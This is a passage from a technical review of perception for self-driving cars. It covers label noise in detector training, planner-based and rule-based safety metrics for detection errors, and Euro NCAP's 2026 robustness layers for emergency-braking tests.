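The losses in the middle column arise partly because the detector has fewer examples to learn from, and partly because it learns to treat unlabelled objects as background. SS3D++ provides more examples by adding boxes that the detector predicts confidently and consistently. It also deletes the lidar points of anything else that might be an object, even at a confidence of 0.01, so that the detector does not learn to treat it as background.

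### Why a consistent mistake does more harm

As with pseudo-labels, a detector's confidence in objects that look alike tends towards the share of them that are labelled with a box. If annotators miss 20% of pedestrians at random, that share is 80%, and the detector still reports all the pedestrians. But if the 20% they miss are always people half hidden by parked cars, the detector learns not to report those people.

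Position errors in labels work similarly. If a network minimises the squared error, its best prediction is the average label across similar examples. With enough of these examples, random shifts of 0.5 m forward and backward roughly cancel out. But the network learns a constant shift of 0.5 m in full, as with boxes in Argoverse 2 that sit too far ahead of moving cars.

In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) compared random and systematic errors in brain tumour outlines. Large random distortions lowered the overlap score by only 4% to 6%. Shifting every outline by 5 pixels in the same direction lowered it by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift lowered it by about 53% for three of the four networks.

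The experiment probably understates the harm of random errors, because the program applied a new distortion each time it loaded an outline. The network therefore saw many versions of each tumour's outline, and their errors could cancel out. In a real dataset, each object has one fixed label, which a network can memorise.

The independent, single-point errors in Kong and colleagues' benchmark are also unrealistic. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) points out that real segmentation errors are spatially correlated. An annotator is more likely to label a whole truck as a bus than to mislabel every tenth point on it, and neighbouring points can't correct such an error because they are mislabelled too.

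### Co-teaching and hard examples

Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so for a while a wrong label usually produces a higher loss than a correct one. *Co-teaching* uses this to filter the labels:

1. Two networks with different random starting weights process the same batch of images.
2. Each network ranks the examples by loss.
3. Each network trains only on the examples that the other one ranked lowest.
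4. The share of discarded examples rises from zero to the estimated share of wrong labels.

The exchange matters because a network that filtered its own examples could keep reinforcing its mistakes. Chadwick and Newman adapted the method to rank objects instead of whole images, so that it can discard a bad box and keep the good ones in the same image. With several types of noise at 50%, AP on KITTI rose from 31.7 to 36.8 with whole-image filtering and to 60.5 with per-object filtering.

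The gain was much smaller on their own recordings, which an existing detector had labelled. AP, measured against human labels, rose only from 30.2 to 32.7. One likely reason is that a detector's mistakes are systematic. If it always misses the same kind of car, the omission fits the pattern in the labels and produces a low loss.

Bhaskar and colleagues used per-object co-teaching to discard suspicious boxes produced by the vision-language model OWLv2. Their filter adds up each box's position and class losses, and the share of boxes it discards rises to 20% halfway through training.

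| mAP for 2D boxes | KITTI | BDD100K | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, no filter | 31.1 | 32.1 | 20.1 |
| Soft targets | 34.1 | 35.1 | 21.8 |
| Co-teaching by image | 39.4 | 36.9 | 23.1 |
| Co-teaching by object | 46.6 | 43.2 | 27.3 |
| Human labels | 90.3 | 51.9 | 29.6 |

Per-object filtering does best on all three datasets, but part of the gain may come from longer training, since the filtered version trained for 300 passes over the data and the unfiltered version for 200. The filter only ranks boxes that OWLv2 produced, so it can't add a box for a pedestrian that OWLv2 missed.

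Filtering out labels with a high loss can remove correct ones. If 100 bounding boxes out of 1,000 are wrong and the filter discards 200, at least 100 of the discarded boxes are right. These are likely to be boxes around hard examples, such as a cyclist in heavy rain, which also produce a high loss. Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) make the related point in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* that a low loss may reflect an easy task instead of a good label.

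Wang and colleagues found that one noise filter, UNICON, took most of its "clean" examples from one photo collection and treated most of another as noise. Adding it to a method for generalising across domains lowered accuracy in new domains from 87.7% to 82.8%. Applying the filter separately within each collection brought accuracy back up to 86.8%. In driving data, a filter could similarly discard most of the night or rain scenes, which are the examples a detector most needs to handle a shift in conditions.

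The opposite strategy is to concentrate on examples with a high loss. In Ryoo and colleagues' tests, this raised AP slightly with clean labels (from 37.4 to 37.7) but lowered it from 16.2 to 13.1 with 30% noise.

### Soft targets and relabelling

Soft labels, or *soft targets*, avoid discarding examples. The simplest version, *label smoothing*, spreads a small share α of the probability evenly over all K classes:

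y′ = (1 − α) × y + α / K

With α = 0.1 and ten classes, label smoothing sets the target for the labelled class to 0.91 and for each of the others to 0.01, so training pushes the network less towards full confidence in a wrong label. *Smooth bounding box for object detection* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) extends label smoothing to box sizes. During training, the method compares each prediction with the original box, a slightly larger one and a slightly smaller one, and counts only the best match. This tolerates errors in size but does not correct a box that is consistently in the wrong place.

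Soft targets that include the network's own prediction can weaken correct labels for hard objects. If the target is the average of the human label and the network's prediction, a correctly labelled pedestrian that the network scores at 0.2 gets a target of 0.6 instead of 1. Training on this target still raises the network's prediction, but less than the original label would.

*Relabelling* replaces suspicious labels. The method in *Towards Noise-resistant Object Detection with Noisy Annotations* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) alternates between correcting labels and training the detector. It first adjusts each box, ignoring its class label, so that two classifiers agree more about its contents and the region looks more like an object. It then uses both classifiers' predictions to produce a soft class label and refine the box again.

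Relabelling an example wrongly can do more harm than discarding it, because a correct label may be replaced with a wrong one. For example, a detector that mistakes a cyclist at night for a motorcycle may change the label to "motorcycle". Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by comparing a doubtful example with typical examples from other domains, where misleading similarities, such as colour, may be absent. On rotated handwritten digits, which are far less varied than real driving scenes, this raised the share of correct labels from 76% to 98%.

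People can also check the suspicious labels. *Confident Learning for Object Detection under Model Constraints* (2026) reports that, in tests on farm images, software recognised missing and extra boxes more reliably than misplaced ones.

### Little evidence for 3D boxes

Few studies combine label noise with distribution shift. A short survey in *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) mostly covers classification, along with drug discovery and fault diagnosis. Kong and colleagues studied the combination for lidar segmentation, but not for bounding boxes. Gao and colleagues removed 3D box labels but tested each detector on the dataset its training data came from.

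*FIND*, the method that adapts a 3D detector during use, comes closest to combining all three. In one test, the researchers moved detectors between datasets and disturbed the predicted boxes that guide adaptation. Shifting the boxes lowered AP for cars by 0.4 points when moving from nuScenes to KITTI, and by 0.9 when moving from Waymo to a corrupted version of KITTI. Removing 10% of the boxes did the most harm, and on the corrupted data it put FIND slightly behind a rival method. However, these errors were in the detector's own predictions during adaptation, and its original training labels were unchanged.

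A direct test could use three versions of Waymo's training data from the original cities: one with all its labels, one missing 20% of its pedestrian labels at random, and one missing the same number of labels, all for partly hidden pedestrians. Training the same 3D detector on each version, then testing it in the original cities and in Kirkland with carefully checked labels, would show how much each kind of omission reduces accuracy in each location.

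## Scoring a detector by what its errors do to driving

Suppose a detector misses a parked car behind the vehicle and a pedestrian in its path. If the test set has as many labelled cars as pedestrians, the two misses lower AP by about the same amount, but only the missed pedestrian is likely to lead to a crash.

The moment of detection matters too. A car at 50 km/h needs about 21 m to stop, assuming a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s².

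| Pedestrian first detected at | Car's speed on reaching the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| 25 m | Stops 4 m short |
| 20 m | 11 km/h |
| 15 m | 32 km/h |
| 10 m | 44 km/h |
| Never | 50 km/h |

At ten frames a second, a detector that first finds the pedestrian at 20 m instead of 35 m misses them in about 11 more frames. AP counts these misses the same as 11 misses of the parked car. Several research groups have therefore proposed scores that weight each error by its effect on driving. Some groups run a planner on the detections, and others apply fixed rules.

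### Comparing two plans

*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (Philion, Kar and Fidler, 2020) introduced the best-known planner-based score, the *planning KL-divergence* (PKL), for nuScenes. PKL uses a planner that is a neural network trained on 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where cars tend to go next. The planner takes a map and the objects around the car over the past two seconds, and outputs the probability that the car will be in each cell of a grid for each quarter-second over about the next four seconds.

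The software runs the planner once with the labelled objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far the two forecasts diverge:

PKL = Σ_Δ Σ_x P_Δ(x) × ln [P_Δ(x) / Q_Δ(x)]

Here P_Δ(x) is the probability of being at position x after time Δ given the labelled objects, and Q_Δ(x) is the same probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0.

Suppose the planner considers two positions at a single moment, "stopped before the crossing" and "past the crossing". With the pedestrian on the list, it gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Without the pedestrian, it gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln (1/9), or 1.76. If the detector instead misses the parked car behind, the probabilities might change to 0.88 and 0.12, a divergence of 0.002.

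The planner behaves much like this on real scenes. When Philion and colleagues deleted five vehicles per scene, PKL rose if the vehicles were close or fast, while NDS stayed roughly the same. False detections raised PKL most when they lay on the self-driving car's likely path.

The researchers also chose 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS disagreed about which of two sets of detection errors was worse, and asked people recruited online which set was more dangerous. Of the 730 responses, 79% matched PKL. But the errors were artificial, NDS had to be adapted to two-second clips it wasn't designed for, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task. The study also measured opinions about danger rather than crashes.

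*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) then applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The PKL and mAP rankings nearly matched overall (a rank correlation of 0.93), but the correlation was only 0.47 among entries with an mAP above 0.45. The choice of score therefore matters most when developers compare good detectors.

Their results for rain and darkness show a problem with using PKL to measure robustness. MEGVII is a lidar detector and MonoDIS is a camera detector. A lower PKL is better.

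| | MEGVII, mAP | MEGVII, PKL | MonoDIS, mAP | MonoDIS, PKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| Rain | 0.42 | 1.12 | 0.28 | 2.52 |
| Night | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.22 |

At night, MonoDIS loses almost three quarters of its mAP, yet its PKL improves. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because there are fewer objects, especially pedestrians. PKL thus depends on both the quality of perception and the difficulty of the drive. Adding simulated fog to the same recordings, as the corruption benchmarks do, would keep the difficulty of the drive constant.

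PKL also depends on the detector's confidence scores, because the planner needs a definite list of objects and a confidence threshold determines which detections are on it. MEGVII's PKL was 0.77 when the threshold for cars was 0.3, but 2.61 when it was 0.9. A detector whose confidence falls in a new city could therefore get a much worse PKL even if its AP stayed the same.

### Which scores predict driving in simulation

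A planner-based score is useful only if it predicts how well a car drives. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this in *closed loop*, which means that the simulated car acts on its detections and then has to deal with the results. (PKL is an open-loop score, because the recording continues unchanged whatever the planner decides.)

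They trained eight types of lidar detector in the CARLA simulator and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave 16 detectors. Each detector drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km through dense traffic in six simulated towns. All of them used the same tracker, neural planner (PlanT) and controller, and the simulator gave the car the correct lane and traffic-light information. They then calculated how strongly each score correlated with the number of collisions and with CARLA's driving score, which combines the distance completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

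The planner-based approach measures the distance between the path PlanT plans from the true objects and the path it plans from the detected ones. The average displacement error is the mean distance over the whole path, and the final displacement error is the distance at its last point.

| Correlation with | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average displacement error | 0.784 | 0.770 |
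| AP weighted by heading accuracy | 0.742 | 0.894 |
| Final displacement error | 0.703 | 0.653 |

NDS was the best predictor of both outcomes. Its correlation with the driving score was 0.82 even without its measures of size, heading and other errors, so matching boxes by centre distance instead of IoU accounts for part of its lead over AP. Giving nearby objects more weight raised AP's correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues explain that this weighting favours cautious cars, which complete less of the route.

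The paper acknowledges that it used only one planner and that the driving score is a simple measure of driving quality. It also tested only 16 detectors. Even if all of them were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.62 to 0.95 for a correlation of 0.85, and from 0.47 to 0.92 for 0.78. The lead on the driving score could easily disappear with other detectors, though the gap for collisions is wider. The study also did not test PKL itself, which compares whole probability distributions instead of single paths.

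Including half-trained detectors widens the range of quality, which makes high correlations easier to get. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that agreement could be much weaker among good detectors. Training and testing were both in CARLA, so the correlations may not hold after a shift in weather or sensors. The results are still a good reason not to replace NDS with a planner-based score. Ordinary scores also took about four minutes per detector to compute, compared with three days for the simulated drives.

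### From a changed plan to a worse one

PKL measures how much the plan changes, but a changed plan isn't always worse. In the crossing example, a phantom pedestrian swaps the two distributions, so PKL is again 1.76. Braking for nobody therefore gets the same score as failing to brake for a person.

Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, proposed a score called TIP that uses the planner's own costs. Many planners give each possible action a *utility*, which is lower for collisions, hard braking or delay, and choose the action with the highest expected utility. If a* is the best action given the true objects, TIP measures how much the perception error weakens the planner's preference for a* over each alternative a, and reports the worst case:

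TIP = min_a { [U_det(a*) − U_det(a)] − [U_true(a*) − U_true(a)] }

U_true and U_det are the expected utilities given the true and detected objects. Suppose hitting a pedestrian has a utility of −100, hard braking −5 and driving on without incident 0.

| | Missed pedestrian | Phantom pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Best action, a* | Brake | Drive on |
| Preference for a*, true objects | −5 − (−100) = 95 | 0 − (−5) = 5 |
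| Preference for a*, detected objects | −5 − 0 = −5 | −100 − (−5) = −95 |
| TIP | −100 | −100 |
| Utility lost by the action taken | 95 | 5 |

TIP gives both errors the same score too, although one does 19 times as much harm as the other, because it measures how much an error distorts the planner's comparison of actions. Li and Yang intend this, since an error can distort the comparison without changing the action. For example, if a detector reports false cones close to both sides of the lane, the car may drive on between them as before. PKL would be near zero, even though the cones could have made the car swerve if their positions had been slightly different.

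In one simulation, a car at 14 m/s failed to detect a stationary obstacle. With gentle braking, it needed about 30 m to stop. TIP scored a miss at 30 m as worse than one at 20 m, where the car would hit the obstacle even after detecting it. PKL scored the miss at 20 m as worse. TIP identifies the last point at which detection prevents a crash, but it gives too little weight to braking that slows the car without preventing the crash. In the opening example, detecting the pedestrian at 15 m rather than not at all reduces the impact speed from 50 to 32 km/h.

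Li and Yang also asked ten drivers to judge 258 pairs of scenes with real detection errors. Where the scores disagreed, the drivers sided with TIP over NDS 82% of the time and over PKL 61% of the time. When the team scored a detector at different stages of training, NDS tended to rise through all 15 passes over the data, but neither TIP nor PKL improved significantly after the seventh.

Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, measure the loss from the action itself. They ran a camera detector on low-resolution and higher-resolution versions of the same picture and passed both sets of detections to a simple braking controller. The loss rises when the controller brakes too little, brakes unnecessarily or keeps changing its command. The *decision value* of the better picture is

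V = loss with low resolution − loss with higher resolution

On all 850 labelled nuScenes scenes, the higher resolution changed the loss in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and worsened it in 47% of those. In one frame, it revealed a bus that the low-resolution version had missed. The bus was outside the car's path, but the software placed it incorrectly and the controller braked hard. Position errors were only part of the cause. When the team gave matched detections their true positions on a subset of 85 scenes, the higher resolution still worsened the loss in 36% of the affected frames.

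This result is compatible with the strong correlations in CARLA, because a change can do harm in many frames and still help overall. On KITTI, higher resolution worsened 34% of the affected frames but cut the total braking loss by 52%. It cut the loss by 16% on the 85 nuScenes scenes, which include no night or rain, but by only 1% on all 850 scenes. The 95% interval for all 850 ran from an 18% increase to a 17% reduction, and a few night scenes determined whether the net effect was positive. A developer who tested only in dry daylight would have overestimated the benefit.

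Decision value is also limited because it scores one decision at a time. Cong and Luong simulated 70 cases in which the extra resolution changed a planner's safety over the next eight seconds. In 57% of them (95% interval 41% to 73%), the effect over eight seconds had the same direction as the effect on the single decision, so the single-step score may predict the longer outcome no better than chance.

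### Rules instead of a planner

A rule-based score needs no planner. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, require a detected box to cover the whole object as seen from the car and to be no farther away than the object. Two boxes for a truck ahead, one 0.5 m too near and the other 0.5 m too far, have the same IoU and centre error, but only the nearer one can pass. A detector could also pass by placing every box directly in front of the car, but the car would then never move, so the rule has to be combined with an accuracy score.

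The team's combined score, NDS-USC, averages NDS and a graded version of the rule. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of 0.70 for mAP, 0.81 for NDS and 0.93 for NDS-USC with the collision rate in the team's earlier closed-loop simulations. Like the PlanT study, these results support NDS over mAP. They also suggest that adding a simple rule can improve NDS. But the team tested its own score, so the result needs an independent check with other planners.

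SparseDrive is a network that learns detection and planning together. When its training was changed to give more weight to the near parts of each object, its collision rate on nuScenes, averaged over ten training runs, fell from 0.111% to 0.078%. Its nuScenes detection score (NDS) also fell, from 52.4 to 51.5, so a developer choosing by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. The road users in these recordings can't react to the car, so the reduction may be different in real traffic.

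Other rules use time. *Time to collision* is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. At 50 km/h, a stationary pedestrian 30 m ahead is 2.2 seconds away. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, convert such situations into the braking they would require. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with a delay t must brake at

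a = v² / [2 × (R − v × t)]

With a delay of 0.3 s, the car must brake at 3.7 m/s² to stop in time if it detects the pedestrian at 30 m, 6.1 m/s² at 20 m and 8.9 m/s² at 15 m. Brakes capable of 7 m/s² could just stop it from 20 m, but not with the 0.5 s delay in the opening example. The score for a missed object is the highest deceleration needed while it goes undetected, and a score of 4 m/s² or more counts as critical. A parked car behind the vehicle scores zero because it requires no braking.

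For a phantom object, the score is the average unnecessary braking multiplied by how long the phantom lasts. In one nuScenes scene, a phantom that lasted 12 seconds and required mild braking scored 17.5 m/s, while a more abrupt one that lasted 1.5 seconds scored 9.5 m/s. Although the score is in m/s, it is better read as accumulated demand for braking than as lost speed, because the highest score in the study was 200 m/s (720 km/h), more speed than any car could lose.

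Scoring misses and phantoms separately shows a trade-off between detectors. For cars in nuScenes, BEVFusion's phantoms caused a total of 4,723 m/s of unnecessary braking, compared with 60,242 m/s for AB3DMOT, a lidar-based system. But the braking scores for missed cars totaled 9,766 m/s² for BEVFusion and 7,550 m/s² for AB3DMOT. Both systems kept detections with a confidence above 0.1, and a different threshold would change the balance between misses and phantoms.

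Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of errors were below their critical thresholds. The number of critical errors depends heavily on which objects the software classifies as able to hit the car. The default test ignores lanes and allows every road user to accelerate sideways at up to 2 m/s², enough to move 25 m in five seconds. As a result, about 90% of the missed cars it classified as critical were not in the vehicle's path. A stricter test, which follows one predicted path per object, reduced critical misses from 2,946 to 47, but it could leave out a pedestrian about to step into the road.

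Any filter for relevance carries this risk. Hoss gives the example of a test that excludes a pedestrian for being too far from the road, even though the pedestrian is running towards the intersection. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) accounts for an object's speed, heading and size, and for the damage a collision could cause. *EPSM* (2025) adds errors in lane detection. Including more factors can make a score more realistic, but somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

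Formal safety rules replace such weights with a definition of danger. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), for example, defines the distances a car must keep. In their 2021 review, Hoss and colleagues describe how RSS separates two kinds of perception failure. A *safety-critical miss* is a situation that is dangerous according to the true objects but not according to the detected ones, and a *safety-critical ghost* is the reverse. Detecting a car in the wrong place can cause either failure.

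A later version compares the actions that RSS allows given the true objects with those it allows given the detected ones. If RSS would allow only braking in the first case but also driving on in the second, the perception error has created a risk. This version would usually ignore a phantom object, because a phantom only removes allowed actions. However, unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. Hoss and colleagues knew of no demonstration of the original idea on real data.

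### One planner, rare events and wrong labels

Planner-based scores can change with the planner. In Cong and Luong's study, 79 frames affected both the braking controller and the learned planner used for PKL, and in 40 of them the better picture helped one and harmed the other. Li and Yang warn that TIP scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner. This is partly an advantage for a company, which wants to know how errors affect its own car. But a software update could change the score of an unchanged detector, and a public ranking needs a planner that represents many different cars. A learned planner can also behave strangely outside the places it was trained on, so in a new city it may be unclear whether the detector or the planner caused a high PKL.

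Errors can also cancel each other out. If a detector misses a pedestrian on the road but reports a false car in the same place, the planner brakes anyway and PKL may be close to zero. The false car may not appear next time, so developers still need to count the two errors separately.

Averages can hide the rare errors that matter most. Suppose detector A has a PKL of 0.50 in 9,999 frames and 50 in one frame where it misses a pedestrian, while detector B has 0.52 in every frame. A has the better mean (0.505) and median (0.50). Guo and colleagues used the median to reduce the effect of outliers, but some outliers may be the dangerous cases.

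Even if a score catches every dangerous frame, the test data must include enough driving for such frames to appear. Hoss and colleagues cite a proposed target of at least 10 million hours between perception failures that could lead to unsafe behaviour. The nuScenes dataset contains about 5.6 hours of driving. If a detector had no such failures in the whole dataset, the upper end of a 95% interval for its failure rate would still be about one failure every two hours.

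The same shortage of crashes affects scores for planners. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares the results of eight driving systems on recorded scenes and in closed-loop simulation. A composite score for safety and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving, but the correlation for its collision component was only 0.45. Most systems scored near the maximum on that component, so it barely distinguished them.

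Closed-loop tests can measure driving failures directly. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) compares perception systems on 155 simulated routes, each with three random variations, and counts missed braking and unnecessary hard braking separately. The steering ignores other road users, so the comparison isolates braking. The paper describes its results as a measure of braking behaviour, not of driving safety.

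All the scores based on recordings also rely on labels. If the annotators missed a pedestrian in the car's path and the detector finds the pedestrian, the planner brakes when given the detections but not when given the labels, and PKL penalises the correct detection as a dangerous false one. If the detector misses the pedestrian too, PKL is zero. An unlabelled person on a far pavement would hardly affect the score. Weighting errors by their effect on driving therefore also gives the most weight to label errors in the car's path.

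The timing errors in Argoverse 2's labels cause similar problems for the rule that a box must not be farther away than the object. They tend to put the label for an oncoming car too close, so a detector that places the car correctly breaks the rule. The label for a car ahead that is driving away tends to be too distant, so a detector can overestimate the distance by the same amount and still pass. Checking the labels in the highest-scoring frames by hand would catch some of these errors.

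## Testing whole cars under varied conditions: Euro NCAP's 2026 robustness layers

In a track test, a laboratory drives a real car at a dummy and records whether the car brakes in time and, if not, its impact speed. The test needs no labels or simulated planner. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme, has rated automatic emergency braking since 2014. In January 2026 it began to vary the test conditions because good results in one fixed test had proved a poor guide to performance on the road.

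Adriano Palao of Euro NCAP told Auto Express that some carmakers had tuned their systems to the tests instead of to real traffic, though others had not. RoboDistill raises a similar doubt because it was pretrained on the corruptions used in its benchmark, which can raise its score more than it improves performance outside the benchmark.

*Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment* (Palao, Schram and colleagues), a 2026 conference paper, describes the new scheme. About 80% of the points for frontal collisions come from a *standard range* of speeds and impact points. Another 10% come from an *extended range* of harder cases, such as higher speeds or a pedestrian near the edge of the car's path. The last 10% come from *robustness layers*, which vary other test conditions, such as the pedestrian's walking speed, the objects at the roadside or the light.

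### A pedestrian walks out from the kerb

In one scenario in Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026), an adult-sized dummy walks into the road at 5 km/h from the side nearest the kerb. The car approaches at 10 to 60 km/h, in steps of 10. The laboratory times the walk so that, without braking, the car would hit the dummy at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the car's width, measured from the kerb side. These speeds and impact points give 30 combinations by day and 30 at night.

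The impact point determines how long the dummy is in front of the car before the collision. If the car is 1.8 m wide, a dummy hit at the 25% point has been in the car's path for 0.3 seconds, and one hit at the 75% point for 1.0 second.

The standard conditions are close to ideal. The track is dry, visibility exceeds 1 km, and nothing nearby resembles a person. In daylight tests, the car does not drive towards or away from direct sun. A robot keeps the car within 5 cm of its intended line.

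Before testing begins, the carmaker predicts a colour for every combination. At 60 km/h, green means no impact, yellow an impact at up to 10 km/h, orange up to 20, brown up to 30, and red a faster impact. The colours earn 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0 in the standard range. The carmaker can base its predictions on simulation or state them without evidence.

The laboratory then tests a random sample of three standard combinations by day, three at night, and two from each extended range. It skips any combination that the maker predicted as red, and allows a tolerance of 2 km/h. In the standard-range runs, it also applies one layer, drawn at random from those the maker has claimed and the laboratory can test on the track. If the result is worse than predicted, the car loses that layer for the scenario, and the laboratory repeats the run without it. A layer that fails in two pedestrian scenarios counts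 as failed in all of them. If the car also misses its prediction without the layer, the maker can pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

Suppose the daytime standard range has 18 combinations, and the maker predicts green for 12, yellow for 4 and orange for 2. This range is worth 0.5 points, so the predicted score is

(12 × 1 + 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5) / 18 × 0.5 = 0.44

A car that passes all three runs keeps the full 0.44. With two passes, it keeps 67%, or 0.30. With one pass, it keeps 33% if the predictions came from simulation, and nothing if the maker gave no evidence.

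### Ten layers, four of them routinely tested

Ten layers apply to this scenario. Euro NCAP's *Verification conditions for robustness layers* (2026) gives exact layouts for several of them.

| Layer | What changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | A person takes over from the robots 4 s before impact | Track test |
| Walking speed | 3 km/h faster or 2 km/h slower | Track test |
| Starting position | 25% closer | Track test |
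| Heading | The dummy's path turns by 10° one way or 20° the other | Track test |
| Clutter | A parked SUV, a bin, a pole, bicycles or bollards near the dummy's path | Maker's field data; track test on request |
| Headlamp glare | A stopped oncoming car with its headlights on, at night | Maker's field data; track test on request |
| Sun glare | Low sun | Maker's field data |
| Weather | Rain, fog, dirt, ice or moisture | Maker's field data |
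| Type | A different kind of pedestrian | Maker's field data |
| Appearance | Different colours, accessories or shape | Maker's field data |

A separate scenario, in which a child steps out from behind parked cars, has an obstruction layer that rearranges those cars.

The faster walk and the closer start both give the car less time. In the standard run, the dummy starts 4 m from the middle of the car's path and picks up speed over the first metre. If it accelerates evenly, it reaches the 25% point after about 3.3 seconds, when a car at 50 km/h has covered 46 m. Starting 1 m closer cuts the time to 2.6 seconds and the distance to 36 m. Walking at 8 km/h cuts them to 2.3 seconds and 32 m. All three distances exceed the 21 m that a car needs to stop from this speed (7 m during a half-second delay and 14 m of braking), but the system must first predict that the pedestrian will enter the car's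 path. Under the table of pass conditions, both layers pass with any result except red, although under the general rule a layer fails whenever the colour is worse than predicted.

For the six layers that rest on field data, the carmaker reports its own recordings from real roads. The Euro NCAP (2026) form defines the minimum performance as detecting and classifying a road user "with high availability", and allows temporary degradation in some circumstances. This is a much looser standard than an impact speed.

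The layers also add little to the score. All ten share 0.125 points in this scenario, so each is worth 0.0125 points out of the 60 for frontal collisions. Across all the frontal scenarios, weather and low sun are worth about 0.75 points each. Together they make up 2.5% of the frontal-collision points, even though poor visibility is central to the Tesla investigation.

### Early results from crashes and research cars

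Crash records support the choice of several layers. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues found that crossings in which the car and the pedestrian both move straight ahead account for 52% to 69% of car-to-pedestrian crashes in their German and Swedish data, and for 63% to 82% of deaths. Pedestrians in reconstructed German crashes moved at about 7 km/h on average, faster than the standard dummy.

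The team also examined 140 crossing crashes in detail. Almost all the scenes contained posts, usually several. In 67 cases, something fully or partly blocked the view. The researchers did not choose these cases to be representative, so the counts are better evidence of what a test should include than of how often each object contributes to a crash. The records don't show that the posts caused any detection failures.

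Before the new rules took effect, Euro NCAP's laboratories tried many test variations on four research cars. In one scenario, an adult dummy runs out from the far side of the road. The laboratories tested 14 variations of this scenario, including speed bumps, traffic cones, a high-visibility jacket, a dark dress, a second pedestrian, and steering that made the car weave by 0.2 or 0.4 m.

Palao and colleagues report that cars which did well in the basic tests generally coped with moderate changes in speed and impact point. They performed worse when they had less time to react, for example when an obscured pedestrian was due to get only 25% of the way across the car's front before impact. Changes to the dummy's speed, direction or starting position usually reduced performance more than changes to the surroundings. However, traffic cones, a parked car or a partly hidden pedestrian greatly reduced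 braking in some cars that had scored well in the basic test.

These results are hard to turn into rates because the paper groups them by whether a change affected none, under half, over half or all of the runs. It describes the research as exploratory and qualitative. A test of four cars can show that a weakness exists, but not how common it is among new models. Euro NCAP did not adopt every variation it had tried.

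### The same impact from different faults

Unlike a dataset score, impact speed measures the performance of the whole system, from sensors to brakes. A detector may find 95% of pedestrians in recorded frames, but the car can still hit a pedestrian it has detected if the decision to brake comes too late.

The drawback of testing whole cars is that different faults can produce the same result. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² stops 13.8 m after the brakes engage. If it starts braking only 10 m before the pedestrian dummy, 0.27 seconds too late, it hits the dummy at 26 km/h. The delay could come from the detector, or from software that delays braking until it predicts with enough confidence that the pedestrian will keep walking. A car that starts braking on time but brakes at only 5.1 m/s² hits the dummy at the same speed.

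Palao and colleagues argue that this distinction has limited value for consumers, which is reasonable, since a buyer needs to know whether the car stops. But an engineer trying to fix the fault needs a record of what the sensors detected. *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* (Perez, Aparicio and colleagues) describes an experiment that compared detections from a camera and a long-range radar on a saloon car with satellite-measured positions accurate to 2 cm. The experiment used Euro NCAP's car-to-car scenarios, not those with pedestrians.

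Darkness degraded the camera's performance the most. The camera detected the target less often and estimated its distance and speed less accurately, but darkness hardly affected the radar. Turning the target car to a different angle also degraded the camera's performance, so the heading layer, which Euro NCAP classes as a test of decision and control, can also make the target harder to perceive.

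Perez and colleagues conclude that carmakers can meet most of the new requirements by tuning the control software, without buying more accurate sensors. This conclusion covers only the layers they could test on a track. They left out weather and appearance, and based on earlier research, they expect both to affect perception significantly.

### Few runs on a dry track

Three runs can easily miss a weakness. If the maker's predictions are too optimistic for 3 of the 18 combinations in the example, a random draw of three misses all of them 56% of the time. Repeat runs also make an unreliable car more likely to pass. A system that brakes too late one time in ten, at random, has a 0.9 probability of passing a given check on the first run and a 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081 probability of failing and then passing both repeats. It therefore passes each check with a probability of 0.981, and all three with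 a probability of 0.981³, or 94%.

The random draw still has some value because the maker does not know which combinations the laboratory will choose. But the maker does know the full list, including the pole diameters (7, 12 or 23 cm), and can prepare for every item on it. The list does not include hazards such as a loose dog or an overturned truck.

The dummies also limit the tests. Their shape and reflectivity imitate a person's, but developers train detectors mainly on real people. Perez and colleagues did not test changes in appearance because they could not be sure that sensors would still recognise an altered dummy as a person. A failure with an unusual dummy may exaggerate the danger to a real pedestrian, and a system tuned to recognise the standard dummy may do worse with real people.

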